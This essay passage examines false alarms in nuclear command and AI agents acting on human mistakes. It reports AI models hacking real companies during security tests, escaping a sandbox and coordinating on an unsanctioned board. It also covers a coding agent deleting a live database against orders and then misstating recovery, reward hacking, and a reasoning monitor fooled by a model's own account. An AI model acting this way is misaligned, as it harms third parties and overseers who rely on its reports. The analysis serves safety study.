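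### Hawaii in 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". Officials first said that an employee had pressed the wrong button, and Knight-Boyle repeats that explanation. But the Federal Communications Commission found that the employee had believed the threat was real, as MPR News (2018) reported.

A supervisor had started an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m., during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but wrongly included the sentence "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. One sent the alert at 8:07, and said in a written statement that he had missed the word "exercise". The other two knew it was a drill, according to the FCC text in NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The officer who sent the alert refused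 an interview, so investigators could not test his account. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* reports that he had confused drills with real events before.

If the worker who sent Hawaii's false alert did think a missile attack was imminent, his error was a misunderstanding rather than a slip, because he pressed the button he meant to press. The software worked, but it let one person alert the whole state. The agency also had no procedure for recalling a false alert, according to WABE's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*. It took 13 minutes to announce the error on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

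The alert had no connection to American nuclear forces, and the military confirmed that it had detected no missile. Requiring a second officer's approval would probably have stopped the alert, since the colleagues in the room knew that this was a drill.

| Alarm | Human part | Machine part | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Testing on a live system | Test data moved to the warning display in an unexplained way | Direct data from working sensors |
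| June 1980 | Line tests that resembled attack warnings | A chip failed | Direct sensor data and inconsistent displays |
| September 1983 | None known in the immediate cause | Satellites mistook sunlight for missiles | Petrov's judgement |
| January 2018 | A badly worded drill and a misunderstanding | None | Nothing before release, then a correction after 38 minutes |

### What near misses can show

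No launch has followed a false alarm, but that fact alone is weak evidence of the system's safety. If each of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had carried a 50% chance of a launch, all four would still have ended without one about 6% of the time, so the record is only moderately strong evidence against even a risk that high. Including the 147 lesser conferences gives much stronger evidence of safety, since a 2% risk at each would produce no launches only about 5% of the time, but most of those warnings were easier to dismiss. The record is also subject to selection bias, because a launch might have left few people to study it.

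The way the alarms ended is better evidence of how well the checks worked. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the warnings against independent data, which contradicted them, and neither the president nor the highest-level conference had yet been brought in. This suggests that the checks were sound. The Soviet alarm seems to have ended more by luck, because another officer might have passed the warning on.

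All of these checks are harder to rely on in a crisis. Let *a* be the rate of real attacks and *b* the rate of false warnings. If a real attack always produces a warning, the chance that a given warning is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that NORAD's equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. Suppose there are two false warnings a year and one real attack is expected in a thousand years. A warning then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. In a crisis week with a 5% chance of attack, the same warning has about a 57% chance of being real. If independent sensors that would miss a real attack only 1% of the time show nothing, that chance falls to about 1.3%. The attack rates are invented to illustrate why independent sensors matter so much when people already expect an attack.

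The political scientist Scott Sagan also disputes official optimism. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials might have gone further in responding to the false alarms if these had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. He also thinks they blamed chips and tapes to avoid admitting that they had organised the system badly. Brown warned Carter in 1980 that an unrelated fault might cause another false alarm, but he remained confident that people would prevent any irreversible action.

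### The case for and against sole authority

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch keeps generals from starting a nuclear war on their own. It gives the decision to an elected official and lets the United States respond quickly enough to deter a surprise attack. Giving an unelected official a veto would weaken accountability to voters. Involving more people would also create more opportunities for delay, disagreement and confusion about whether an order was valid.

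When one person can order a nuclear launch, that person's mistake, haste or illness can determine the outcome. Kennedy took strong painkillers, and Nixon drank heavily before he resigned. Overconfidence is harder to detect than either, and during an attack others have little time to challenge it. Sole launch authority is an extreme form of concentrated decision-making, which replaces many small, independent errors with a single error that may allow no recovery.

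The argument from speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way. It does not explain why a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first should be able to act alone, since there may be hours or days to consult. The case for sole authority over first use depends more on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and on the fear that any restriction would make American threats less credible.

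Requiring a second person's consent would prevent some unjustified launch orders, but it would also delay or block some justified ones. If the country is under attack, blocking an order could undermine deterrence. Before a first strike, a delay usually does less harm, and there is more time to find a mistake. The benefit depends on whether the second person would disagree with the president. The Defense Secretary might not, because the president appoints him and can dismiss him, and both would probably be relying on the same intelligence.

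### Proposals to limit it

Reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. The Congressional Research Service lists four proposals in Congress:

- **Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (H.R. 669 and S. 192).** The president would need approval from Congress for a first strike. Critics say this could interfere with the president's command of a war that has already begun.
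- **Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (H.R. 3564).** The Defense Secretary would have to certify that a first-strike order was valid and legal.
- **A no-first-use policy (H.R. 2603 and S. 1219).** The United States would give up the option of using nuclear weapons first.
- **Notice to Congress (H.R. 8902).** The Defense Secretary would have to tell Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Notice alone would not give anyone a veto.

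As of late 2026, the president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent. Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if one became law, a court might strike it down, because it remains unresolved whether Congress can limit the president's power to launch, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

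The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggest requiring both the Defense Secretary and the Attorney General to certify a launch order, except under enemy attack. The exception would keep retaliation fast, but someone would have to decide whether an attack was under way. A false alarm could confuse that decision and remove the certification requirement when it was most needed.

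William Perry, a former Defense Secretary, and Tom Collina would instead take land-based missiles off high alert and end the option of launching them on warning of an attack. This would give the president time to discover a false alarm, even if the president kept sole authority to launch. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. He would rather send out more submarines and put bombers on alert when tension rises, so that the president could accept losing the land-based missiles, though this would help only if tension rose before the warning.

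### Human control and AI

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decision. None of these commitments is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia joined neither of the international ones.

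The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still process warnings or recommend responses. The three Western states' promise also covers actions critical to informing that decision. But a person who approves every step may still have no independent reason to think the warning is true.

Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could prepare a nuclear strike if it lost contact with leaders and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a bunker would then have released the launch orders, so people were formally involved, but those officers would have had little information and nobody to ask.

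AI might help officers spot an impossible pattern sooner, such as the random 2s of June 1980, and leave the president more time. It could also do harm if it combined all the sensor data into one confident assessment and officers stopped looking at the separate sources. In 1979 and 1980, people used those sources to overrule the display. Human control can work as a check only if officers have direct access to the separate sources, enough time to compare them and permission to report that the system is wrong.

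## AI agents acting on their users' and testers' mistakes

In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. The reverse confusion occurred in 2026, when AI models practising on invented companies broke into real ones. On 30 July Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. It later found a fourth case, from January.

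Knight Capital's order router could not detect that its orders made no sense. An AI agent can read the evidence available to it and stop, so its conduct matters as well as the person's mistake. An agent that does what its instructions and set-up imply is carrying out a human error. If it breaks an instruction or takes harmful steps outside its task, that is agent misconduct, regardless of the person's mistake. Many incidents involve both human error and agent misconduct.

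### What the testers got wrong

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. Testers invent a company, hide secret information (the "flag") on one of its machines, and ask the model to break in and find it. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that normally block hacking so it can see what the model is capable of.

Irregular, an Israeli security firm, built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two firms left the machines connected to the internet, and neither firm noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not where they could or could not look for the flag. In one test, the invented company had the same name as a real one.

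The missing limits and the unlucky name would have done no harm if the network had been sealed. Anthropic admitted in a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic began looking for intrusions on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models, and found three within a day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, so it found the January case only in August, about seven months after the intrusion. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active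 work, whereas the Citigroup trader cancelled the mistaken basket after 14 minutes.

The July search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so checking only a few runs would probably have missed them. Four of the six were runs of the same test, so the risk was concentrated in a few flawed set-ups. Even an event that happens once in 20,000 runs has about a 99.9% chance of happening at least once in 141,006 independent runs.

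### What the models did

The January case comes closest to pure human error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the run, but Anthropic had misconfigured the command, so it failed. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information. In its written reasoning, the model never questioned whether it had permission, and only rarely considered that the machine might not be part of the exercise.

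Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, so it searched more widely and found the real company with the same name. In four runs, it took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In at least one, it deleted a user's account. It recognised in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real but continued.

An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising the company's name.

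Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a harmful software package in a public library for programmers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated and did not seriously reconsider.

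In July Anthropic said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. It now found biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

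One experiment supports the charge of bias particularly well. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original model's run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the original model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with changes, to see what would have stopped each model:

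| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | No significant change |
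| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the connection was to the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

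Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference; its mistake was about whether it had permission. Anthropic asked it partway through the run whether it had authorisation, and it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had none. It raised the question of authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

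The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. In reruns from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But the chance would stay near 5.5% if whatever kept it going through the first ten also kept it going through the rest. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

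These results need some caution because Anthropic was investigating itself, AI graders sorted most of the results, and each rerun began partway through a transcript that had often already gone wrong. Still, the results make it hard to blame the set-up alone, as does another incident that Anthropic describes. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions over an internet connection that the testers had deliberately given it.

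### One contractor, four companies

Irregular also ran tests for Meta, Google and OpenAI, and models from all three got into outside systems. Constantin (2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*) reported that Irregular considered all of these breaches, including Anthropic's, one issue and told the companies about it in late July. The companies disclosed it separately, with Google last, in September.

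In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems. Google's models stopped their attack after identifying the target website as real, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*.

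Irregular told reporters in August that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning the models had not broken out of a sealed environment (Semafor, *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that these tests had not been isolated as intended, and that the fix was straightforward and took less than a day.

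Four rival companies, each with its own safety staff, therefore had the same weakness at the same time. Their separate tests all depended on one supplier, much as LTCM's many lenders had relied on the same reputation and limited accounts.

The human error at Meta and Google is clear enough, but the models' share of the error is much harder to judge because these accounts do not show what the companies had told the models or how much contrary evidence the models passed over. If Globes is right, Google's models behaved better than most of Anthropic's, although they too stopped only after starting an attack.

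The companies have disclosed different amounts of information, so ranking them would be unreliable. Anthropic looks worst partly because it has published the most, including the transcript of the Mythos 5 run. Even so, its account changed substantially within six weeks. Lahav has given few technical details. Some victims had not noticed the intrusions, so a company that has never searched its records may have had similar cases without knowing it.

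Outside checks have not yet filled the gap. In August METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

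METR has also agreed to investigate the four Claude intrusions, with access to transcripts and staff, but no findings seem to have appeared by early November. METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is a separate project (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). For now, nobody outside the companies can say how often a faulty set-up leads to an intrusion.

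### Coding agents with access to live data

Agents have also deleted ordinary users' data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

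Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

The agent broke a clear instruction, so this was misconduct. But Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete live data. In Citigroup's terms, the freeze was a soft limit. Lemkin had given the right order, so a more careful user would not have helped much, but the people who designed the agent's access could have prevented the loss.

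Amazon's case is more disputed. In December 2025 a service that shows cloud customers their costs went down for 13 hours in one region. Employees told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any other tool could have led to the same result. After the outage, it required a second person to review access to live systems.

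Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, and its explanation doesn't settle whether the agent's choice was sensible. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live environment. But if Kiro had no instruction against it, the agent was mainly carrying out a human error.

### Sorting the incidents

In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went well beyond what OpenAI had asked them to do. They got out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, not a connection someone had left open by mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that they broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000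 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 took part in the attack.

The last three columns below are judgements about whether each change would have prevented the loss.

| Incident | Type | More careful person | Narrower permission | More questioning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Mostly executed human error | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Opus 4.7 | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Both, with the worst conduct of the four Claude cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
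| Research model | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it had stopped sooner |
| Meta | Human error, model's share unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Google | Human error, model's share unclear | Yes | Yes | Reportedly limited the harm |
| Replit | Broken instruction | Designer yes, user no | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Executed human error, by Amazon's account | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Hugging Face | Misconduct | Uncertain | No, the agents broke through the barrier | Yes |

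Narrower permissions would have prevented nearly every loss. In Irregular's tests, though, the firm had meant to isolate the machines, but nobody checked that the isolation worked. Knight made the same kind of mistake when it didn't check whether the eighth server had received the new code.

### How much the agent matters

Azernews' *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports a harsher verdict from the publication Effort, which holds that Anthropic and Irregular are fully responsible for their incidents. This view is defensible because people chose the set-up, gave the models false information and failed to watch them, and a model cannot pay damages. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

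But who should answer for an intrusion is a separate question from what caused it, and the causes do not divide neatly into shares. For these tests,

$$P(\text{intrusion})=P(\text{open connection})\times P(\text{attack}\mid\text{open connection})$$

so bringing either factor down to zero would have been enough. When Anthropic simulated a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At those rates, switching to a newer model would cut the chance of an intrusion by a little over 60%. A check that caught nine open connections in ten would cut it by 90%, and doing both would cut it by about 96%. The nine in ten is invented, and the simulated test had no legitimate solution, so these figures only illustrate how the two factors combine.

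Fixing the set-up is therefore the easier and more reliable remedy as long as the barrier holds, which it did not at Hugging Face. Sealed tests may also be less informative. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. If testers do that, the agent's own restraint matters much more.

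Effort also reported that the hacking stopped when engineers told the models not to attack real systems. Anthropic's reruns only partly support this, because a reminder stopped Mythos 5 far less often once a few turns had passed. A clear limit in the original prompt might have worked better than one added late in a run that had already gone wrong, but the reruns did not test that.

### What changed afterwards

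Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It has since resumed both with new rules. Before every evaluation, testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. Checking for a solution matters because three of the four Claude intrusions began after the model had failed to reach its target or find the flag there.

Testers also have to state what is off limits, and phrase it as an order. Anthropic's example is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the order still applies, but the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

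Making agents more questioning is harder, because an agent that stops at every doubt is of little use and a security test is supposed to reward persistence. Giving the model an acceptable way out may work better, since the research model always took one soon after losing its target, and the early Opus 4.6 had tried to leave by itself.

The recklessness may also come partly from earlier human mistakes. Models learn by earning rewards on practice tasks, and some of Anthropic's tasks rewarded cheating. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the practice environments it was using. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

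To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the version from before this training did not go nearly as far. This result makes faulty training a plausible contributor, but Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and such reasoning did not become more common during training.

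Anthropic has also added a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the run and alert a person. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because it relied on the model's explanation that the environment was simulated and nothing real was at risk. Société Générale's staff similarly closed alerts because they accepted Kerviel's own explanations. Monitoring network traffic avoids this weakness, because it detects connections to outside addresses regardless of what the model writes about them.

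## Does AI raise a person's reach faster than their judgement?

The testers at Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood a network connection, and AI models then worked for hours on the basis of that mistake. Some of the models also behaved recklessly. Suppose developers cure the recklessness, so that an agent does only what its principal (the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out) has asked. The principal can still ask for the wrong thing. The worry about this comes down to four premises:

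1. AI increases what one person can set in motion.
2. It improves that person's judgement by less.
3. An AI that faithfully does what it was asked also carries out the mistakes in the request.
4. Checks on mistakes do not grow in step with reach.

If all four are true, ordinary errors will do more damage, even if the AI never disobeys. If AI multiplies the reach of each error by ten, the expected loss stays the same only if the product of three other factors falls to a tenth: how often people err, what share of their errors the checks miss, and how much is lost before someone steps in.

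This does not make AI harmful on balance, because right decisions reach further too. Suppose a person decides wrongly with probability *p*, a right decision gains *b* for every unit it controls, and a wrong one loses *l*. A decision that controls *R* units is then worth, on average,

$$R\,[(1-p)\,b-p\,l]$$

which is positive whenever *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *l*). If a wrong decision costs ten times what a right one earns, more reach pays on average for anyone who is wrong less than one time in eleven. The average stops being a good guide once a single loss is large enough to ruin someone, so the argument is mainly about the worst losses.

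Alignment researchers have debated a broader version of this question. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and people may do the same. Someone who suddenly gains great power may judge badly because their experience has not prepared them for it. An AI that searches for whatever its user likes most could find options that exploit weak points in the user's judgement, as addictive games do. It could also produce a persuasive but wrong moral argument, even when the user sincerely asks for help.

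Others reply that people can reason explicitly and so notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and that a well-meaning AI would help its user work out what they value before doing anything drastic. I think this is only partly convincing, because cults and extreme political movements attract people who reason at length, and an AI could recognise that someone needs help without being good at giving it. The broader version is hard to test, but software development offers some evidence on the four premises.

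### One engineer and a million lines of code

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

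In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. The workflows added just over a million lines of code. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

Three engineers work roughly 700 days in a year, so by this estimate Sumner did in 11 days what would have taken about 60 times as many working days by hand. The estimate needs some caution because Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and nobody tried the manual version for comparison. He was also using a model that Anthropic had not yet released. But even if he overestimated the manual work tenfold, his reach still grew about sixfold.

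Willison (2026) independently checked Sumner's claim that Anthropic had already put the new version of Bun into its coding tool, Claude Code. He found the version number 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code, when the latest public release of Bun was 1.3.14. This supports Sumner's claim but doesn't show how well the port worked.

The task suited AI unusually well because the old program defined what the new one should do, and a large set of tests could show whether it did. Someone who asks AI to design a new product has no such definition or tests.

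*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports more ordinary figures for 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting ("merging") them. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

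AI was probably not responsible for all of that. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though they argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

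The first premise therefore looks sound, but the size of the increase varies widely. It was perhaps 50% for a typical developer at this company and may have been sixtyfold for Sumner. The rest of the argument matters far more for someone in Sumner's position than for a typical developer.

### Does judgement keep up?

The second premise can be true even if AI improves everyone's judgement. If someone's reach grew sixtyfold and nothing else changed, they would have to become sixty times less likely to make a given error for the expected loss to stay the same. In Moore and Healy's quiz experiment, the true score fell outside people's 90% ranges about 27% of the time. An adviser that eliminated this overprecision would cut the misses to 10%, less than a threefold improvement. Predicting quiz scores is very different from choosing a project, but it is hard to think of any advice that would make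 a competent person sixty times less likely to choose the wrong one. Judgement could plausibly keep up if reach grew by only half.

AI improves some people's work. He et al. cite studies in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI in writing and customer support, but also research in which people performed worse with AI on tasks beyond the model's abilities. In programming, it was still mainly experienced developers who could check AI's output, and access to AI widened the gap between them and other developers. Heavy reliance on AI may also erode the skills people need to check it.

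People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The sample was small and the tools are now well out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI. The developers' mistaken belief is more interesting, because they had just done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

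Sumner made the opposite mistake. He did not expect the port to work and planned only a week's trial, but he changed his mind within days as the tests began to pass. His case suggests that people correct their views of AI when they get quick, clear results, which METR's developers did not have.

A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that the main risks of military AI come from this over-reliance and not from the technology itself. The essay offers no new data, but the Société Générale staff who accepted Kerviel's explanations show how easily people stop checking a source they trust.

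Flattery makes reliance on AI worse, because approval from an adviser that approves nearly every plan is very weak evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose 80% of a manager's plans are sound. A frank adviser approves 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the unsound ones, so a plan it approves has about a 92% chance of being sound. A flattering adviser approves 98% of the sound plans and 90% of the unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance only from 80% to about 81%. These figures are invented, but they show how a manager could consult an AI about every decision and feel much more confident each time with almost no added justification.

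None of this directly measures whether people choose better goals when AI helps them. I think the second premise is very likely true where AI multiplies someone's reach many times, mostly because their judgement would have to improve so much to keep up. Where the gain in reach is modest, the question is open.

### When the AI does exactly what it was asked

The Bun port contains a small example of the third premise. Bun keeps long file names in a list of blocks, and the old code had an error at the end of that list. The list could hold 8.4 million names, so hardly anyone would have reached the error. Claude copied the error into Rust. It also left a temporary number in place of the block size, which cut the capacity to 270,272 names. Real projects exceeded that limit, and the new program crashed.

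A more independent agent might have corrected the old error, but unrequested corrections can also cause trouble. The old version of Bun ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files. The new version used a stricter Rust function that crashed on the byte, so the team went back to ignoring it. An agent often cannot tell from the code alone whether something odd is a mistake or a choice that users depend on.

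An AI agent that follows its instructions faithfully passes on the mistakes in them unless it notices them or asks about them, and one that departs from its instructions adds mistakes of its own. An agent can notice a contradiction or an absurd number quite easily, but it has much more trouble noticing that a consistent, well-written request serves a bad plan.

### What happened to the checks

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

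| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, because the total roughly tripled while the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. But the number without any human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

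He and colleagues found little sign that code quality suffered, though one would expect it to if human review had been catching many errors. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project. This is evidence against the simple claim that more AI and less human review mean more errors per change.

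The number of errors can rise even if the error rate stays flat. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8 on the same comparison. A developer who makes twice as many changes at the same error rate will make twice as many mistakes. The company may well accept that, because it also gets twice as many useful changes.

Revert rates also provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If one change in 100,000 causes a catastrophe and weaker review doubles that rate, the expected number of catastrophes among the study's 196,212 pull requests would rise from about two to about four. The revert rate would not visibly change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

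Studies of open-source software, which anyone can read and offer changes to, give mixed evidence on how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot? (2026)* found that most pull requests (proposed changes) by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that changes from people with little stake in a project got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost? (2026)* summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

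These findings can all be true. Maintainers may merge many small AI changes without looking and spend longer on the few that worry them, which would be a sensible use of limited time if they can tell which changes need attention. People may also give agents easier tasks, so a fast merge is not necessarily careless.

People who direct many agents are the group most relevant to the argument. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* looked at open-source projects for AI research and development and calls them "fleet operators". Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For fleet operators' pull requests, the share was below 30%, or about 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout.

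That gap exaggerates the effect of AI, because the same group already worked with less oversight than others before agents were in use, with a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024. The overall difference between AI and non-AI pull requests, typically about eight percentage points, also disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Still, review fell furthest among the people whose reach had probably grown most, as one would expect from the fourth premise.

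The Bun port is partly a counterexample. Claude wrote a million lines in 11 days, or about 3,800 an hour, day and night, so nobody could have read the code as it was being written. Sumner read a lot of it but relied on other checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing tests then ran on all six versions for different operating systems and processors, with more than a million individual checks on some of them. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running before he merged the code.

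The tests were more independent than the reviewers, because people had developed them for the old program in a third language, TypeScript. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code and could miss the same errors it did. Every check missed 19 known errors, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust dropped a necessary step from the finished product but kept it in the version that developers use for testing.

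So checks can grow in step with reach when someone has already built a good automatic test of success. But Bun's tests couldn't show whether porting to Rust was a good idea. If it had been a mistake, the agents would have carried it out just as efficiently and the tests would still have passed.

### Can AI supply the missing judgement?

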